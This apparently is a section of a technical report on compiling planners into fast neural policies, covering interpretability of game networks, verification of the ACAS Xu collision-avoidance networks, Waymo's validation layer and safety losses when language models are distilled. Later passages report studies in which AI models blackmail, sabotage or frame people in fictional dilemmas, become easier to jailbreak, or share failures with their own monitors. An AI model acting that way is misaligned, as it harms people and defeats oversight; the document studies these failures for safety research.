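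In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and also influences them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps. Sometimes the network walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box, and training rewards this. A compiled policy for a robot could acquire a similar habit. If engineers saw movements with no physical purpose and trained them away to save time, they might make the policy's later choices worse.

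Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain sets of internal numbers, one for each direction, form maps of the level. A high number at a location means that the network will push a box in that direction when the box gets there. Fixed weights extend these paths one square at a time, and so encode how each push changes the box's position, which is part of a world model. Obstacles put negative numbers on the map, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps. An alternative path can then replace it.

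### How opaque a compiled policy is

These results show that not every compiled policy is a black box, but chess and Sokoban are favourable cases. The board is a grid, and many of these networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square, so researchers know where to look. A robot's learned state may have no such layout. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a per-square design for Leela. The design added over 100 Elo points to the engine's strength and made the network's internal activity easier to trace to particular squares, so making a network easier to interpret need not weaken it.

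Engineers can use the planner to supply labels for probing a compiled policy. For any state, they can log the predicted trajectory, the guardrail penalty for each option and the route the planner rejected, then test whether the network encodes the same quantities. No such record exists for a network trained on human examples.

Even so, a probe gives engineers much less information than a planner's log does. They have to show by experiment that what they read affects the network's choice, and Leela's forgotten puzzles show that this link can fail in the unusual positions where they need it. The Sokoban analysis, the most complete of these, covers only part of one network. Interpretability helped with KataGo's flaw only after the attack had revealed it. Wang and colleagues then compared two positions that differ by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without, and traced the difference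 to a few sets of numbers in one layer.

### From a plan to an objective

If engineers find a plan inside a compiled policy and show that it controls the robot's actions, they know where the robot is heading but not why. They can't tell from the plan alone whether the network avoids people or just dark upright shapes. To find out, they have to vary the scene and see which changes alter the plan, or find the numbers the network uses to rank its options. This step would also reveal whether the network has acquired an objective of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues feared.

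Finding objectives and constraints inside a network is harder than the Sokoban results suggest. The backward paths start at the target squares, so the plan reveals part of the objective, but the researchers already knew the targets and could look for them. The negative numbers at obstacles come closest to an internal constraint in these studies. But a wall stops a box whether or not the network represents it, so a plan that ignores walls always fails, and training corrects it. A guardrail forbids something that is possible and often quicker, so training does little to teach the network one that rarely matters.

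Leela's tendency to choose safe moves can't replace a guardrail either. A chess player can give up anything except the king to win, and the training search rewards king safety only as far as it helps to win. Other considerations can therefore outweigh this tendency, as they can a soft penalty, and nobody chose how much weight it gets.

A more direct test would give the planner a second objective. Researchers could penalise a chess engine for losing its queen, even in games it wins, and distil its search into a network. Positions where the quickest win requires losing the queen would stand in for the rare guardrail states. Researchers could count how often the network gives up the queen where the planner would not. They could also train a probe to predict the planner's penalty from the network's activations, then change the activations the probe uses. If the move stayed the same, the network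 would encode the penalty without using it to choose the move.

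## Case histories: aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system whose main objective is safety. It advises a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce the table, and others have tested both the table and the networks.

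The table holds the expected cost of every possible advisory in every listed state, so engineers can compare the networks with it much as they would compare a compiled policy with its planner. It is not strictly a planner, because all the searching is done before take-off.

### Compressing the table into 45 networks

The table comes from a model of how two aircraft are likely to move. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of an encounter to compute the expected penalty for each advisory in each state. The penalties cover both collisions and needless alerts, so collision avoidance is a soft constraint, as in LeCun's planner, though presumably with a very high weight.

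A state has seven parts: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a thinned version with 120 million states and five scores for each. This version still needed over 2 gigabytes, while older aircraft computers have perhaps 120 megabytes available. A single 2.4-megabyte network could reproduce the scores but took 50 times as long as looking them up. They therefore trained 45 small networks, one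 for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at a time, so a decision takes about as long as a table lookup.

Training the network to minimise squared error on the scores worked badly, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. In states where the table commands a particular turn, a network trained this way chose the same turn only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, and agreement rose to 90 to 94 per cent.

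The new training target also encouraged networks to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory's score and the rest. Designers tune ACAS Xu by applying penalties to the table's scores during operation, for instance to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a score of 10 and a strong left turn 9.5, where higher is better. A penalty of 1 on the weak turn switches the advice to the strong one. But a network that has learned scores of 11 and 8.5 will still advise the weak turn after the same penalty. This is a documented case of a compiled policy not responding correctly to a change in its objective, and Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks with the penalties included.

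The networks also blurred a penalty for declaring an encounter over while the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet. This penalty begins abruptly at the edge of a narrow band of states. Julian and colleagues removed it from the training data, calculated it by formula at each decision and added it to the network's output. This moved one safety term back outside the network, where engineers can read and change it.

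They compared the results over 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Policy | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Penalty calculated outside the networks | 1.56 | 4.4% |
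| Also retrained with the added costs | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first networks had 25 per cent more near collisions than the table. The final networks had slightly fewer, although the difference may be due to chance. In some encounters a network did better because its output varied smoothly between states, while the table rounded each state to the nearest entry.

These averages don't show how well the networks copy the tables when an aircraft needs to turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that required a turn. If nine states in ten were clear, a network with 98 per cent agreement on those and 60 per cent on the rest would score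 94 per cent overall.

Some of the disagreement may come from the tables, because Boniol and colleagues used a different grid of states from the one Julian and colleagues describe. Some may also be harmless, as when a network advises a strong left turn instead of a weak one. Even so, the figures are consistent with the general problem with rarely active constraints.

### What Reluplex proved

A network takes continuous inputs, so no number of simulated encounters can cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that can search a whole region of inputs for one that breaks a stated rule. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule holds throughout the region. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that can be on or off, giving about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The solver leaves most units undecided and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it can't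 otherwise make the equations consistent. For one rule, it needed about 52,000 splits across 42 networks.

They checked ten rules about the networks' advice. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten rules on the five original tables, one for each previous advisory.

| Rule | Networks | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | held in 41, undecided in 4 | broken in 3 of 5 |
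| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | held in 1, broken in 35 | broken in 3 of 5 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | held in all 42 tested | held in all 5 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | held in the 1 tested | broken in 2 of 5 |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | undecided in the 1 tested | broken in 2 of 5 |
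| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | broken in the 1 tested | held in the 1 relevant table |
| 6, 9 and 10. Other rules for particular regions | held in the 1 tested for each | held in all 5 |

The clearest evidence of damage from distillation is that the network violates rule 8, which the table satisfies. The solver took about 11 hours to find an input where the network and the table differ. Simulations had already indicated this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Breaches of rule 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

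The tables' own breaches are harder to interpret. Rule 5 covers one network, while the tables break it for two of the five previous advisories, so at least some of the breaches lie outside what Reluplex tested. Boniol and colleagues' method stores only the final advisory, so it can't test the scores in rules 1 and 2 in exactly the same way. A rule may also be wrong, because it expresses what a person expects of good advice, while the table minimises expected cost over the whole encounter. Departing from the rule may therefore be justified. Whether engineers blame rule 5 or the table for a breach depends on which one they treat as the specification.

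### Why correct advice at each moment is not enough

Each of the ten rules concerns the network's output at a single moment. Suppose a drone is flying at 200 feet per second and another aircraft is coming straight at it, 20 seconds from meeting it. A steady weak left turn moves the drone about 1,020 feet to the side in that time. If the advice alternates between weak left and weak right every five seconds, the drone moves only about 260 feet, well within the 500 feet that count as a near collision. Yet every advisory in that sequence commands a turn, as rules 3 and 4 require. The network takes the previous advisory as an input, partly to discourage such reversals, but this does not rule them out.

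Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, argue that verification has to include how the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included this motion in their analysis of all 45 networks. They assumed conditions that favored the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

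Bak and Tran started from the near collisions and worked backwards, one second at a time, to find the earlier states from which the networks' advice would lead there. If such a path reaches back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km), an encounter exists that starts at a safe distance and ends in a near collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the search finite, then replayed each encounter without rounding to make sure that the danger was real.

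The search usually found an unsafe encounter in under a minute. In one, the network advised a slow drone to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone could not get away in time. In another, the drone was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it when the network turned it back into that aircraft's path. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

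Random testing would have found few of these encounters. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 near collisions per batch at constant altitude, but only about one near collision per 14 batches when the altitude difference was changing. Nearly all involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder, whereas the backward search also found cases at more ordinary speeds.

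When the drone's speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the same method proved that no encounter leads to a near collision. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, the search again found an unsafe encounter.

### From unsafe encounters to probabilities

Most real aircraft do not follow instructions perfectly, and an unsafe path may be extremely unlikely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) therefore calculated probabilities in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They studied VerticalCAS, an open-source system that advises aircraft to climb or descend and is loosely modelled on the ACAS X family.

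Their method divides the possible states into small cells. A verification tool lists every advisory that the network could give anywhere in a cell, and the calculation assumes the worst of them:

P(cell) = the largest value, over the possible advisories a, of Σ T(next cell | cell, a) × P(next cell)

P is the bound on the probability of a near collision, and T is the probability of moving from one cell to another. If a cell allows two advisories, one with a 1 per cent risk and the other with a 4 per cent risk, the whole cell is assigned a 4 per cent risk. Splitting the cell separates the two cases. In a simplified problem, the bound for encounters starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation was 100 per cent with the first set of cells. Using smaller cells where the risk varied most lowered the bound to 2.7 per cent for the same network.

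For the full system, the probability of a near collision is at most 6.05 per cent from any state 40 seconds out. The worst starting state has both aircraft descending fast. The model assumes that the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20 per cent of the time after an advisory to climb or descend. The original table had slightly lower probabilities, but this doesn't show that the network is more dangerous, because the table's figures are estimates and the network's are upper limits. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores for a network with four numerical inputs, and Katz and colleagues say that the method would not scale to images.

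### Whether drones use the networks, and whether the table was safe

The ACAS Xu standard uses lookup tables rather than neural networks. GlobalSpec's published scope for the standard's algorithm description, EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), refers to optimised lookup tables. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) call the networks an alternative design in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, and Boniol and colleagues describe certified tables whose logic is "used in operation". A commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness claims that onboard versions of ACAS X use neural networks, but it conflicts with these more technical sources.

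It is less clear how many aircraft carry any version. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the newly designed system does not fit on current aircraft computers. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, said in undated slides that nobody had applied for certification under the existing order for the crewed versions. The unsafe encounters therefore show a weakness in a proposed replacement, and there is no good evidence that they put any aircraft in service at risk.

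The table also allowed near collisions in Julian and colleagues' simulations, but those included sensor noise, so they do not establish how it would behave under Bak and Tran's ideal conditions. No one seems to have published a test that replays Bak and Tran's encounters with the table, which would settle whether distillation caused both kinds of failure. When the intruder appeared too late for a slow drone to escape, the table would probably have failed too, because it covers about the same range. Distillation is a more likely cause when the advice changed as the intruder's direction passed 180 degrees, because a correctly computed table should give nearly the same scores on both sides of that line.

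### Keeping the table's answers

Engineers can also avoid the problem by compressing the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees in which identical branches share one copy. The diagrams reproduce the table's advisory in every listed state and shrink each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. On a desktop computer, they were also faster on average than the networks. But they store only the final advisory, not the scores the full system needs to weigh the risks from several intruders at once.

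Christensen and colleagues keep the network but store corrections for its mistakes. They run it on every state in the original table and, wherever it gives the wrong advisory, record the state and the correct answer in a small second table. In flight, the system checks the second table first and uses the network only if the state isn't there. The best networks were right in at least 97 per cent of states, and the corrections covered the rest. For a simplified horizontal system, the network and corrections together took up nearly a thousand times less space than the original table. The guarantee covers only the states in the original table, so the system must either round its measurements to those states or rely on the network's unchecked answers between them. The complete standard also has up to 10,000 times as many states as these test systems.

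Both methods need the teacher's answer for every state that matters, and no one can list every scene a household robot or car might encounter.

### Waymo's distilled driver

Driverless cars do have to deal with such scenes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its system in December 2025. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) says the company was trying to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company trains large "teacher" models from a common foundation model. One drives, another simulates traffic, and a third, the critic, looks for bad driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo distils each into a smaller "student".

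The teacher that drives produces sequences of actions, but Waymo does not say that it finds them by searching for the lowest cost. The teacher may therefore be a network rather than a planner. If so, the student may still copy it badly, but distillation does not remove a readable guardrail cost, because the teacher had none. Waymo also trains the driver by reinforcement learning in the simulator, so the finished student probably does not just copy the teacher.

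In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based" and says it tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo considers the layer essential because a single network that turns camera images into steering commands is too hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

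As with any run-time check, the validation layer's protection depends on how independent it is of the model it checks. In the 2025 description, the part of the foundation model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and the foundation model supplies the list of objects and the road layout needed for checking. If the car's student model works the same way and fails to detect a barrier, it may plan a path through the barrier, and the validation layer may approve that path. The critic and the simulator come from the same foundation model, so they could share this failure. Waymo may have other safeguards, such as separate sensors for the validation layer, but neither description mentions any.

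*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), from Woven Planet, a Toyota company, uses a simpler check. Its planner is a network trained on 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer tests whether each planned path is physically possible and free of collisions, and substitutes a safe alternative if the path fails. The rules reduced the learned planner's collisions by 95 per cent. The company also tested the combination on a real car in San Francisco.

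### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's overall record is good. The company reports 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers, depending on the type of crash, over more than 170 million driverless miles (Tsui, 2026, in *ML at Waymo*). The company says the total had passed 200 million miles by August 2026.

Public information does not show whether distillation raised or lowered the crash rate. The crash figures cover the whole system, including its sensors, maps and validation layer, and they also depend on where and when Waymo chooses to drive.

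A single failure would not show whether distillation was the cause, either. Suppose a driverless car entered a stretch of road closed for construction. The teacher might have made the same mistake, the student might have lost an ability the teacher had, or the sensors or map might have given both wrong information. Waymo says its validation layer checks every path, so the layer would presumably have approved this one, but its approval would not explain why the driver proposed the path.

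In such a case, Waymo could test these explanations by running the teacher on the car's recordings. If the teacher stopped where the student drove on, distillation would be the likely cause. If both drove on, the fault would have arisen before distillation. The company could also publish how often the validation layer rejects the student's trajectories, and how often it would reject the teacher's in the same scenes. If it rejected the student's ten times as often, that would be a clear warning, even if the layer caught every error and the crash rate stayed low.

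Mileage alone cannot replace such tests. If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars will have met it about 20 times in 200 million miles, and could have handled it badly every time with little effect on the overall crash rate. A kind of failure that never occurred in that distance could still happen as often as once in 67 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation is also valid only if the driver stays the same, but Waymo keeps retraining it, and each new student could make mistakes that the previous one did not. Disproving a guarantee takes far less evidence. Bak and Tran needed only one encounter, whatever its probability, to show that the ACAS Xu networks were not safe in every state.

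## Experiments on language models trained to answer without deliberating

Language models are only a partial parallel to LeCun's design, because no component scores every possible answer on an explicit cost and picks the one with the lowest. A language model writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and in some this includes reasoning about safety rules. But the reasoning may leave out a rule, or the answer may not follow from the reasoning. These models therefore have no formal guarantee for distillation to remove, and researchers can only measure how often a model behaves badly before and after it.

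Like planning, written reasoning is slow, and training can move its results into the network's weights. Engineers stored a correct answer for each input to ACAS Xu, but developers can't do that for language models because nobody could list every request in advance.

### Removing the rules but keeping the reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to apply written safety rules.

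1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model a request together with the relevant part of its safety specification, and the model writes reasoning that refers to those rules, followed by an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the first model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
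5. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning further, with the second model supplying the reward.

After step 4, the model must recall the rules from its weights, but it still reasons about them before each answer. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter code to ask how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, identifies the user's aim of avoiding the police, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that answered at once would have to do all of this without writing out any intermediate steps.

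Older safety training methods used the rules only to decide which answers to reward or imitate. OpenAI points out that the model then has to infer the rules from labelled examples. LeCun's compile step has the same weakness, because the network is trained only on the planner's choices. Deliberative alignment avoids this by including the rules in the reasoning that the model learns to write. But if OpenAI changes a rule, the model will presumably keep recalling the old one until the company retrains it or puts the new text in the prompt.

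The first of these models, o1, resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Training away the reasoning

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to LeCun's compile step. The Meta researchers cite LeCun's 2022 paper and also describe compiling slow thought into fast responses. They had Llama 2 answer many questions by a slow method, such as rephrasing the question first or reasoning step by step. They kept an answer only if the method gave it consistently, for instance in a majority of repeated attempts. Then they discarded the intermediate text and fine-tuned the same model to give the final answer directly.

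| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Factual questions with a misleading opinion attached | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two answers is better (agreement with experts) | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| School maths problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

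On the judging task, the distilled model wrote 4 tokens instead of about 2,000. It beat its teacher on three tasks, partly because the consistency filter removed many of the teacher's mistakes. Without the filter, accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5 per cent. Practice also helped, since accuracy on that task rose from 30.0 to 69.5 per cent when Yu and colleagues distilled the model's own direct answers, with no slow method involved.

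The model probably failed at maths because each step needs the result of the one before, and it had nowhere to write the results down. Yu and colleagues say only that maths requires a very different kind of reasoning. Errors in the training answers can't explain the failure, because about 57 per cent of those answers were correct, and a model that had learned to reproduce the teacher would have scored far above 7 per cent.

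None of the five tasks tests a safety rule, though resisting a misleading opinion comes close. If the pattern carries over to safety rules, a rule that a model can apply by recognising a type of request should survive distillation fairly well. A rule that depends on predicting what several actions will lead to is more like the maths problems. The consistency filter might also do harm, because it discards cases in which deliberation gives different answers on different attempts. For a safety rule, those would include the borderline requests, where examples would help the student most.

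Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones can do more without written steps. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He treats this as a safety problem because developers can learn less about such a model by reading what it writes. It may also mean that more kinds of deliberation can be distilled into a fast policy now than in 2024.

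### Safety in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Most measurements of safety before and after distillation concern DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models from other developers on R1's output. These smaller models still write out their reasoning, so the measurements show how copying another model affects safety, but not how removing deliberation affects it.

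They also differ from LeCun's policy module in their starting point, because some of the smaller models had already had safety training. A student can therefore fail to learn its teacher's caution and forget its own as well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested a student, the model it started from and the teacher on the same harmful requests. The figures are the percentage of safe responses:

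| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | Distilled student | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |

On the first test, the student scored 6.9 points below Llama, while a perfect copy of R1 would have scored only 1.3 below, so imitating a less safe teacher explains little of the drop. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning itself eroded Llama's earlier safety training, as other researchers have found with ordinary fine-tuning. Imitation explains more of the drop on the second test, where the student scored 27.2 points below Llama and a perfect copy would have scored 20.8 below. On cyberattacks, the student was safer than R1, presumably because it kept some of Llama's behavior.

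Reasoning itself doesn't seem to make these models unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini, from the series trained with deliberative alignment, gave safe responses to 70.1, 95.4 and 80.9 per cent of the same requests. The R1 models refused a request when their reasoning identified it as unsafe, and answered when their reasoning didn't address safety. Llama, by contrast, usually refused immediately. A student trained to skip R1's reasoning might therefore lose the step that produces the refusals, unless its training data taught it to refuse directly.

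The number of unsafe responses also doesn't measure how much harm each one could do. When both Llama and the student gave an unsafe answer to the same question, the student's tended to be more useful to the person asking. The student had also learned some of the persuasiveness of its teacher, R1, along with its reasoning. In simulated phishing, where a model tries to trick someone into giving up information, average skill on a scale from 0 to 5 was 1.61 for Llama, 1.96 for the student and 2.89 for R1.

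An overall average can hide changes in opposite directions. The student scored more than 20 points below Llama on safety in some categories of the first test, but 11 points above it on hateful and toxic content. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models and also finds mixed effects. On harmless prompts, toxic output rose from 17.7 to 20.3 per cent and agreement with stereotypes rose from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent. In one privacy test, however, leaks of personal information fell from 22.4 to 5.1 per cent.

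### Distillation or missing safety examples

These losses could come from distillation itself or from training data with too few examples of safe behaviour. One way to tell is to train the distilled models on more of these examples and test them again, as *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) did with six models distilled from R1. Before the extra training, the distilled models were about 2 percentage points worse than their starting models at identifying risky content in Chinese, and somewhat less likely to refuse. Afterwards, their accuracy was 83.1 per cent, against 76.2 for the starting models, and they gave harmful answers 1.6 per cent of the time, against 5.6. The distilled models could therefore learn safer behaviour that distillation on R1's output had not taught them.

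However, adding safe examples doesn't always work. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained students on only the safe responses from R1, but the students still gave harmful answers. The reasoning before R1's safe answers often ignored the danger or wavered between helping and refusing. A filter removed much of the bad reasoning but left the wavering, which was a main cause of the remaining harm. R1 had refused after wavering, but a student that learned to waver could then either refuse or help.

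A student can also become less safe by learning from refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models on a teacher's safe responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. All three became easier to jailbreak. When the researchers trained the models on only simple refusals, the jailbreak success rate fell 1.7 and 6.7 points below its original level for two models and rose 7 points above it for the third, so the choice of examples explains much of the damage. All three models also got worse at maths, even when the examples were changed.

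Researchers disagree about who should write the training examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) argues that a teacher's responses differ too much from what the student would naturally write, so it has the student write its own, with an added instruction warning that the request is harmful. A separate model selects the safe responses, and the student trains on them without the warning. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that such self-training helped only slightly with a 7-billion-parameter student of R1, which had given harmful answers to 80 per cent of one set of harmful requests. Stronger teachers produced much safer students. A weak model may be unable to write reasoning good enough to learn from.

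On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student writes the responses and the teacher corrects them, as the planner does in DAgger. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports how one student's response to a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites changed during this training. After 250 steps, the student apologised but still described some tools. After 500 steps, it refused and named none. It had learned the opening words of a refusal before it learned to refuse, so a test that looked only for an apology would have passed it at 250 steps.

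### Which training targets carry a rule into new situations

The training examples so far vary in quality, but all show the model what to do in cases much like the tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training also explains why the model should act that way. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

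| Additional training data | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same kind of situation and the same good behaviour. To get the explanations, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to act openly and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instruction before training. OpenAI does much the same with its safety specification. In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These examples look much less like the test, but they worked with about a twenty-eighth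 of the data.

The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered more than the subject. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no extra training.

Training on cases like the test also made the test less informative. It lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas but did not improve results on separate, broader audits, whereas training on the advice data did. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. Engineers who train a compiled policy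 on every guardrail state they can think of, then test it on more states of the same kind, could overestimate its safety in the same way.

Explanations may help because the same actions are consistent with many rules. The robot, for example, might have learned to avoid dark upright shapes instead of people. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed the same ambiguity in language models. They trained two models on documents that discussed different statements of values, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour, and the models learned different values from those examples.

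Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in related experiments the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and that training on documents about good or bad AI made little difference in realistic tests. The two studies used different models and different documents, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

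Lindsey was fairly pessimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so part of what it had learned was tied to the name. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on larger models. But researchers could already measure these problems well, while a rarely needed guardrail may fail in a way that nobody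 has thought to measure.

The nearest thing a robot has to an explanation is its planner's record. Engineers could train the compiled policy to output the predicted trajectory, the guardrail penalty and the rejected route along with the action. In the room with the person, the network would then have to both predict a penalty of 5 for the fast route and choose the slow one, which would be difficult if it had learned only to follow the usual path. The results with Claude make this worth trying, but they come from a model that still writes out its options before it acts. A robot in Mode-1 would have no time for that, and it could predict the penalty correctly and still fail to act on it, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.
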